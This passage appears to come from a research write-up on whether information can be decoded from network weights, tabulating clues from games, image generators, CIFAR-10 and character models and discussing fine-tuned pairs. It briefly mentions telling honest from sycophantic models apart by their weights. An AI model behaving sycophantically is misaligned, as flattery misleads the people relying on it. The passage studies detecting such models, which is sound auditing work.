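None of these experiments fits a weighted sum of raw parameters, so none tests linear decodability directly. They show that some reader can extract certain information, and the explanations that came with the answers indicate what kind of calculation each clue needs:

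| Clue | Networks | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All six actions that move up have positive output biases | Freeway | Weighted sum |
| The output biases resemble the average training image | Image generators | Weighted sum |
| Some inputs have large first-layer weights | Breakout and Pong | Sums of squares |
| The outputs fall into two groups | CIFAR-10 | Products of weights within a layer |
| A later head looks for what an earlier head has written | Character models | Products of matrices from different layers |

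A linear decoder can directly use only the clues in the first two rows. Both come from output biases, so it could use them even if the networks started from different random weights. The other clues would require a nonlinear step first, at least for separately trained networks.

Fine-tuned models are a less clear case. Claude's copying score for a Gemma head depends on the product of two matrices, V and O. If both models in a pair start from V₀ and O₀, and training changes these by ΔV and ΔO, the product changes by

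V₀ΔO + ΔV O₀ + ΔVΔO

As with Gram matrices, only the last term is nonlinear in the changes, and it is small if the weights have moved little. A linear decoder might therefore detect much of the difference between honest and sycophantic models, but three pairs are far too few to fit one. The game experiments also have too few networks. Kundu trained only one per game, so nobody knows whether Freeway's positive biases would appear with another seed.
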